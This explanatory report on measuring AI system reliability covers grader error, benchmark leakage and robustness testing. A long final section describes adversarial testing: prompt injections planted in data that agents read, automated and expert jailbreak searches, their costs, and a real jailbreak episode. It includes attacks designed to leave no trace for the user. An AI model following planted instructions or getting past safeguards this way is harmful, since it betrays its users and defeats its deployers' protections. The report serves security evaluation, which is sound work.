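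Neither margin includes the error that comes from the choice of grader. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI graders judge 141 responses from four leading models to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall score, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. In the study's safety and political-ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included such effects. If the same were true of the Chinese test, a margin of 2 percentage points would become about 4 to 7 points once such effects were included.

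Adding test questions makes this problem worse. The usual confidence interval narrows with each question, but the error from the choice of grader does not shrink. In Messing's simulations, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew. Using three graders and three versions of the grading prompt cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

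### Samples unlike real use

A confidence interval applies to the population from which the testers drew their cases. If applicants to the hospital differ from the people in the test set, adding more cases of the same kind makes the estimate more precise for the tested population but doesn't show how accurate the system is for the hospital's applicants.

Kaur measured how far two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This does not make them bad tests, because their designers meant them to represent misuse, and the real queries came mostly from ordinary users. The test prompts might resemble what attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks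 to compare them with. Until someone compiles one, nobody can convert a 2% failure rate on such a benchmark into a failure rate for ordinary users or attackers.

### Test questions that leak into training

A model that saw the test questions during training can score well by recalling the answers. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured this effect by deliberately leaking answers to models. Each of the 2,048 programming tasks had four choices, and a secret record determined which was right, so a model that hadn't seen the record could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each of two models, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks. On the same tasks, the version that had seen the answers scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher than the one that had not. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the advantage, so a provider cannot fix a leak by paraphrasing its questions.

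Leaks in real models are harder to measure because developers rarely disclose their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found direct evidence of leaks in some openly available base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each of four models a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to write other questions from the same test and their official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test.

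The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85% to 69%, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. The others lost between 1.3 and 5.0 percentage points. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them. But the adjustment also misses any question that a model remembers without reproducing it in full.

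Testers can also look for the problem by slightly altering familiar tasks. In the same study, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 programming tasks in their original form and 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder, but a buyer who relied on the original scores would expect too much of both models.

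### Faulty answer keys and automated graders

Even with fresh and representative questions, a score can be inaccurate if the marking is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model passes each one if its solution satisfies tests that it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the instructions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so they rejected correct solutions.

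A leak can hide this kind of fault. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the problem didn't state. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks were broken too. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete solutions pass.

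Automated tests can also accept work that people would reject. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that pass rates were about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under SWE-bench's automated grading. METR had adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that projects had previously adopted. Some rejections were for poor style, and the models had no chance to revise their work as a human programmer would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

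Many answers have no simple automatic test, and developers increasingly have one language model grade another. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how the grader's mistakes affect the score:

observed failure rate = *F* + (*T* − *F*) × true failure rate

*T* is the share of bad answers that the grader flags, and *F* is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. If *T* is 90%, *F* is 5% and the true failure rate is 1%, the observed failure rate will average 5.85%. Grading more answers will bring the observed rate closer to 5.85% but won't correct the grader's errors.

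To correct the result, the provider can have people label a small sample, use it to estimate *T* and *F*, and solve the equation for the true rate. But when failures are rare, small errors in those estimates change the corrected rate a lot. If the provider estimates *F* at 4.5% when it is actually 5%, the corrected rate comes out at about 1.6%, which is more than 50% above the true rate. Feng and colleagues account for this uncertainty by making the pass mark stricter when the human-labelled sample is small.

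AI graders make more errors on some tasks than on others. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a grader that compared answers with a reference agreed with human reviewers in 95% to 96% of 100 cases. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, the AI grader marked 62% of answers correct and human reviewers 72%, often because the grader rejected correct answers that lacked detail. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gave graders no reference answers and found them more reliable at spotting violent content than unsafe financial advice.

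Adding more AI graders helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how the two sentences in each pair relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models together were right on 72.0% of the 1,000 pairs in the main set, and the best single model on 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. A panel like Messing's depends less on one grader's quirks, but it cannot remove errors that all the graders share.

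### Averages that hide weak groups

A tool can be accurate on average but do poorly for one group, as with the ranker's faulty file converter. If 5% of applicants trained abroad, and the tool that checks qualifications is right about 60% of them and 92% of domestic applicants, its overall accuracy is still about 90%. Testing more applicants in the same proportions would only confirm that figure.

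Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated separate scores for groups in several medical data sets. In a set of 99,492 hospital records, AUC differed by 0.262 between demographic groups, more than half the 0.5 difference between random guessing and perfect ranking. The system passed their check for stable outputs when the same information was recorded differently, so a provider that ran only that check would have missed the gap.

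Measuring accuracy separately for each group takes more test cases. In a test of 1,000 applications, about 50 would come from people who trained abroad. If the tool were right about 45 of them, the confidence interval would run from 79% to 96%, which is too wide to show whether the tool is as accurate for them as for everyone else. To match the precision of the overall result, the provider would need about 1,000 applications from that group, and would have to seek them out rather than rely on a random sample.

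## Testing robustness to changed conditions

A system's accuracy on last year's nursing applications indicates its accuracy on next year's only if the two sets are alike. The sets never match exactly, so testers also change the conditions and measure how far performance falls. They can alter the test inputs, collect inputs from another place or time, or prove mathematically that small changes to an input cannot affect the output. These methods address unintended changes, and deliberate attacks need separate tests.

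### Noise, blur and paraphrase

Testers take cases with known correct answers and alter each one in a way that should not change the answer, such as by blurring a photograph or adding typing errors to a question. They then run the system on both versions and compare the results.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on photographs with altered brightness or contrast. It identified 75.9% of ordinary photographs correctly. With the strongest changes, accuracy fell to 60.7% for brightness and 9.1% for contrast.

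Language models also handle some changes better than others. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), typing errors cut accuracy on one task from 96% to 80%, and rephrasing cut it on another from 98% to 71%. Making the text longer lowered accuracy on a third task by only one percentage point. A provider therefore can't use a good result on long résumés to predict how its ranker will handle misspelled ones.

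Comparing average accuracy can also hide instability. Suppose the ranker orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and rewriting the résumés makes eight correct decisions wrong and eight wrong ones correct. Accuracy is still 80%, but 16 decisions have changed. Chen and Xiao's reversal rate avoids this problem by counting every changed decision.

Either measure covers only the alterations the testers thought of, at the strengths they chose. Real changes also tend to occur together. A certificate scanned with a cheap phone camera, for example, may be dark, blurred and crooked at once.

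### Other places, times and groups

Testers can gather and label new cases from real conditions that were absent from the training data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) took satellite-image classifiers trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on pictures from 2016 to 2018. They also tested wildlife classifiers on photographs from automatic cameras at new sites, where the angle, lighting and background differed.

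The number of new sites matters as much as the number of cases. If a tool works at five randomly chosen hospitals, the formula for rare failures shows, with 95% confidence, that it would fail at no more than 45% of hospitals. Testing thousands more cases at the same five hospitals would not lower that figure.

Small groups cause a similar problem. In most of the data sets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), each minority group had only two examples in the data that researchers used to choose a model. Scores on those data greatly overestimated performance in the final test. A model that guesses between two answers will get both examples right a quarter of the time, so researchers who try many settings will soon find one that does so by chance.

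Labelling new cases is expensive, so some methods try to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared these methods and found that they failed when groups in the data carried strong spurious correlations, which are patterns that accompany the right answer without causing it. For example, if most of the forged certificates in the training data came from one scanner, a tool might learn to recognise the scanner. An estimate made without labels could easily miss that mistake, which is one of those a provider most needs to find.

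### Proving that small changes are harmless

One widely applicable way to prove that small changes cannot affect an output is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. The most common answer becomes the output. No change to the original image smaller than the following radius can alter that output:

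R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- R is the radius. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, or how strong it is.
- pA is the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. Testers use a cautious low estimate from their sample of copies.
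- pB is the probability of the runner-up answer, for which they use a cautious high estimate.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal, bell-shaped curve. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

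In the proof, the worst classifier that could have produced those probabilities has a flat boundary between the two answers. The boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the image, so only 1% of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side. Each standard deviation is 0.5, so the image would have to move 1.16 towards the boundary before half its copies crossed it and the output could change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

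A radius of 1.16 is small. It allows 1,000 pixel values to change by about 9 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels to change by less than one step. Stronger noise can extend the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. "Proven accuracy" is the share of images for which the output is correct and provably stays correct for any change within the radius.

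| Radius | Noise (σ) | Ordinary accuracy | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The proof does not cover images from a new hospital. A different scanner or tissue stain changes nearly every pixel, often by far more than the radius allows, and a new patient's image isn't a slightly altered copy of an old one. The hospital could calculate a radius for each new image, but this would show only that small changes to that image would not change the output. If the classifier misreads the new stain, it may give the same wrong answer for every image within the radius.

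Small changes are harder to define for text than for images, because text has no equivalent of a slightly darker pixel. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers can define small changes in other ways, such as swapping listed synonyms, but a proof that a model is robust to those swaps doesn't cover new slang missing from the list. The model may also have no information about words coined after its training.

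### Whether a test score predicts performance elsewhere

Tests on new data would matter less if ordinary test scores predicted their results. Early research on image classifiers suggested that ordinary scores might do so. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. When plotted on a transformed scale, the results usually fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 98% of the variation between models for the satellite images and 88% for the wildlife photographs. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line.

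This means that the model with the better test score will usually also do better under the shift, but accuracy on the new data was often much lower than on the original test. To predict the size of the drop, a provider has to know where the line is, which requires someone to have already tested other models on the new data.

The pattern also has exceptions. It weakened under some artificial changes, notably random noise. Models that scored 95% on familiar tissue images scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from a hospital outside the training data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse under the shift. In such cases, a developer that picks the model with the best score on familiar data will miss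 the best one for the new conditions.

D'Amour and colleagues explain part of this with underspecification, meaning that many different models are equally acceptable given the training data and test score. Their example is a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Early case counts would look the same in both cases, but the model's peak is about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second.

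Large neural networks can also score alike on ordinary tests but differ when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones, and a copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the altered ones. In another experiment, 100 language models performed about equally well at judging whether sentences had similar meanings. But the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. That difference could matter a great deal to a company that builds a résumé ranker on such a model.

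The two sets of findings are compatible, because Miller and colleagues compared models over a wide range of accuracy, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were nearly tied. A provider can reasonably use test scores to choose a model that scores 90% over one that scores 60%, but it needs tests under changed conditions to choose between two that both score 90%. It should also repeat those tests whenever it retrains the model, even if it changes nothing else.

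### Newer evidence from language models and agents

Researchers have since tested AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The researchers reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typing errors. In separate runs, they changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

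Robustness here is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Most models scored close to the maximum of 1 when formats changed, but rewording still lowered the scores of many, by widely varying amounts. The newest models generally did a little better. Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, a score that combined robustness, consistency between runs and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a more capable agent is more reliable to the same degree.

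Researchers have also tried to predict individual errors from a model's internal computations. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms*, methods that used the internal features driving a model's answers predicted correctness under changed conditions better than the model's output probabilities did. One of these methods performed best on eight of ten tasks. But a company that rents a language model over the internet usually can't inspect its internal computations, so the ranker's provider may have to rely on testing.

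### Breaking the surrounding system on purpose

Article 15 of the AI Act also requires resilience to faults in a system's surroundings. For example, an agent that screens nurses might find that a professional register is offline or that an applicant's attached certificate is missing. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), many faults of this kind are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, so testers cause them deliberately through fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces a well-known form of it, chaos engineering, to Netflix, whose engineers caused failures in parts of the company's live service to check that the rest kept working.

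To test an agent's robustness, evaluators place a program between the agent and its tools. On selected calls, the program returns an error, delays the reply or alters it. Two studies from 2026 show that the result depends largely on which faults the evaluators choose.

Rabanser and colleagues injected faults, mostly timeouts, server errors and usage limits, into 20% of calls, and most models did nearly as well as they had without the faults. But the procedure allowed up to three retries, with a 30% chance of success on the first, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, so only about 2% of all calls ended in failure. The good scores are evidence that agents cope with brief interruptions.

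Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested agents by injecting faults based on problem reports in 1,774 public collections of tool software. About 91% of the injected faults were permanent. The agents' average task-completion score, as judged by another language model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. The agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs, so a test that only counted finished runs would have missed most of the damage. People tend to report permanent faults more often than temporary ones, so Iannillo and colleagues present their mix of faults as a stress test. A provider that wants to predict failures in use would need fault rates from its own records.

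When a tool is permanently broken, even a perfect agent may be unable to finish its task, and it should tell the user. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tests whether agents do this, using 100 tasks with problems such as a missing attachment, denied permission or out-of-date data. In some tasks, the user says the matter is urgent or presses the agent to hide the failure.

An agent can report only the faults it notices. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models a series of multi-step tasks with one fault injected into each. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. The 58.8% may overstate how often they noticed the fault, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault. Telling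 them to check every result made no measurable difference. If the nursing register returned another person's valid registration, the screening agent might well accept it.

Kraishan's experiment also shows why such tests need a comparison without faults. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a tool disappeared, 39.9% of runs matched a fault-free run, a clear drop. The other faults had effects within the normal variation between runs. A tester who assumed that fault-free runs always match would have blamed the faults for differences that occur anyway.

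Fault injection can also make a safeguard look better than it is. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector caught every planted failure in an agent that extracts data from technical documents. The test planted failures by taking away certain tools, and the detector checked whether the agent had used those tools. The detector would have missed an agent that used all of them on the wrong document.

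Silent faults can arise anywhere between an agent and its tools, for instance when connecting software cuts off a long reply. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) therefore recommends testing the whole configuration at deployment and periodically afterwards.

### Provoking a feedback loop

Feedback loops are harder to test before release because they develop over time and involve people. A provider can still create one in a simulation. The provider gives the ranker a small, arbitrary preference, such as a five-point advantage for résumés in a certain font, then simulates recruiters' choices, retrains the ranker on those choices and repeats the cycle.

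The 5-point advantage will grow to about 12 points after five cycles if each cycle multiplies it by 1.2, but shrink to under 2 if the multiplier is 0.8. The simulation can therefore reveal a dangerous design before it affects any applicant. But the multiplier depends on how often recruiters choose from the top of the list, which the provider can only estimate until real recruiters use the ranker.

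## Adversarial testing of security and safeguards

Attackers, unlike a faulty scanner that garbles résumés at random, look for a change that works and try again after each failure. Adversarial testing, which Article 55 requires for the most capable models, imitates that search. Testers use it to check for hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of someone else's system. An applicant does this by planting an instruction in a résumé. They also use it to check for misuse, in which a user tries to get past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

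### Planning and running a test

The testers first state who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. For the ranker, the attacker could be an applicant who controls only their own résumé, has never seen the ranker's prompt and wants to reach the top ten. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumed a better-informed attacker. In its public competition, each participant controlled part of one email, file or web page that an AI agent would read. The participant also saw the agent's conversation with its user and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know so much, so the researchers treat the competition's success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

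Many teams use both programs and people to run adversarial tests. Programs can try thousands of variations of an attack overnight, while people notice weaknesses that nobody programmed a test for. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The red team at the UK's AI Security Institute sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied.

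Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured how much expertise helps in attacking AI safeguards. Their research nonprofit, FAR.AI, built a toolkit that combines 67 mostly public techniques. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 reliably broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5, and 18 reliably broke those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 expert-designed combinations, 385 reliably broke Grok's safeguards and 231 reliably broke Gemini's. The experts mostly exploited the same weak areas more effectively and did not find new ones.

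The budget limits how far any search can go. In its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests.

Testers should define success before they start. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one risk area. A lower threshold would have given the same count or a higher one. Definitions can also differ within one study. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human attacks counted as successful only if the agent both obeyed the planted instruction and finished its user's task. Automated attacks counted whether or not the agent finished the task, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

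Without an agreed definition of a jailbreak, disputes about whether one occurred arise after the results are published. In June 2026, a researcher published what looked like a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reported that Anthropic said some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

Testers also need to record every attempt, including the failures. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The researchers report the first rate, but a company could make the same system look four times weaker or stronger by choosing which rate to report.

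Test results also depend on how successful attacks are judged. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts. Five AI judges rechecked each apparent success, and at least four had to agree for it to count. Rechecking only the apparent successes removes false alarms but cannot recover real successes that the first check missed.

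Finally, the developer fixes the weakness and the testers try the original attack again, along with variations on it. The retest should also include requests that the model ought to answer, as in China's chatbot standard. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures whether models refuse harmful requests under common attacks and whether they answer harmless ones.

Testers don't always retest safeguards after a developer changes them. When the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it developed a jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that the institute could not verify the final version, so outsiders don't know whether the fix worked.

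### Public competitions

The largest published tests are competitions in which anyone can attack AI agents for prize money. The security company Gray Swan ran two of them with government institutes and AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, and Dziemian and colleagues describe the second.

| | First competition (March–April 2025) | Second competition (published March 2026) |
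|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the first, participants tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They succeeded against every model in every scenario. In the second, the attack usually also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply, so that the user would not notice. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

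Both competitions show why testers should attack the whole product as well as the model. In the first, 5.7% of the attacks that participants typed into the chat succeeded, compared with 27.1% of those hidden in data that the agent read. A tester who only chatted with the agent would have missed the more dangerous route. In the second, 8.9% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when it used software tools, and 16.2% succeeded when it operated a computer through screenshots. An employer that connects the résumé ranker to its email system may open a route that the provider never tested.

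Testing the bare model can also overstate the danger, because the product may have defences that the model lacks. Fable 5, for example, comes with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests.

### Why the number of attempts matters

By the formula for rare failures, an attack that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The table shows the same calculation for the lowest and highest success rates in the second competition.

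| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts the attacker will get. A job applicant usually gets one attempt per vacancy, and will probably fail if the ranker follows only 3% of planted instructions. But an applicant who tries 50 employers with the same ranker has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, if the results are independent. A criminal with several chatbot accounts may get thousands of attempts, unless the company notices and closes the accounts.

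Real attempts are not independent, and an average can hide large differences between targets. Of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% succeeded, all in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If participants had spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios, the success rate in those 13 would have been about 1.4%. An attacker with 100 attempts would then succeed about 76% of the time in those scenarios, compared with the 39% in the table, and, as far as the competition shows, never in the other 24.

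After the first competition, the researchers collected 4,700 successful attacks and used them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, they broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked at least once, so a beginner would need more attempts.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run and tests every model in the same way, but real attackers can study a defence and adapt to it. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so a defence that did nothing would have appeared to stop nearly every attack. When the attacks adapted, most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attack protected the agents much less.

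*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that up to 50% of adaptive attacks got past defences that let few fixed attacks through. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so the researchers ran them on only 40 cases, chosen because the models were vulnerable in them. The 50% is therefore probably higher than the rate across all cases. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

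An adaptive test can fail to break a defence without showing that the defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence that its developers tested with a program designed to improve its attacks by learning from earlier results. The program received no signal about which attacks were better, so it could not improve them. The paper does not count this in the defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

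FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5 in its leaderboard tests, which exclude attacks that adapt to a particular model. Yet the UK institute had found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain some of the difference. But Penligent, a security vendor, says OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the institute found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch. The testers developed some of them within hours, although they had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning partial inside knowledge of the system.

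Even among the attacks it covers, the leaderboard's test could have missed many jailbreaks. None of the 1,000 random combinations succeeded, so by the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of combinations could still work. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks.

### How long safeguards withstand experts

Government testers often report how long a successful attack took to develop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Jailbreaks were becoming harder to develop for some systems. An expert took 10 minutes to get past one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another released six months later.

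That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but it comes from only two searches, and a lucky guess could have made the second much shorter. The tasks also differed, because the first tester found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the second had to invent a new attack.

Progress was also uneven. Developers had concentrated on preventing biological misuse, and the institute often found it much easier to get models to comply with other harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, gives this as one reason a model can look robust in its system card and then produce toxic output for users soon after release. According to the talk, some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, while others' took five hours.

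More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences, so a buyer cannot infer good security from good general performance.

### Fable 5 before and after release

Fable 5 is a rare case where tests before release can be compared with attacks found later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at release that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

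Amazon researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor because weaker models could do the same things, but the administration took it more seriously. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix it before the controls were imposed.

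By Anthropic's account, the tests predicted the general pattern correctly, since attackers found narrow jailbreaks and no universal one had surfaced by 30 June. But thousands of hours of testing left a gap that outsiders found within days. The tests also produced no public estimate of how many narrow jailbreaks to expect. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for AI flaws, said it had 11 working ones before the publicised case. 0DIN has a commercial interest in reporting a high number, and the count does not show how harmful the jailbreaks were.

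Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but a persistent attacker might still get through. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The US testing centre CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, called them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests from ordinary users.

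### What a failed attack can show

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search shows only that these testers did not find one with the access and budget they had. Developers reply that no safeguard can be perfect, and that making attacks more expensive is still worthwhile. FAR.AI measures security by how much an attack costs. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak with their toolkit costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost above $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, if such a jailbreak exists.

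The reply is sound when attackers have little money or skill. A longer search also gives the developer more chances to notice and block the account, and delay gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. The UK institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

But most of the effort falls on the first person who finds the attack. Once someone publishes it, others can copy it with almost no work, which is why the institute's expert needed only 10 minutes for the first of its two models. An attack that works on one product can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model.

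Automation can also lower the cost of finding new attacks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's first leaderboard left out this and other adaptive methods, so the $14,000 figure does not apply to an attacker who uses it. A cost estimate should state its date and the attacker's tools, and testers should repeat it as time passes or the tools change.

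Attackers can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. They have no reason to spend $14,000 breaking Fable 5 if Grok 4.5 can do the same job for $58. Strong safeguards on one model therefore matter most for abilities that less protected models lack.

### Comparison with ordinary software security

Software companies have long hired people to attack their products and offered bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. AI developers have adopted bounties too. Anthropic opened a bounty programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for such reports, when it restored access to the model. Bounties let testing continue after release and involve more people than a developer could employ. But the number of reports also depends on how much the programme pays and how many people take part, so a month with few reports is weak evidence of security.

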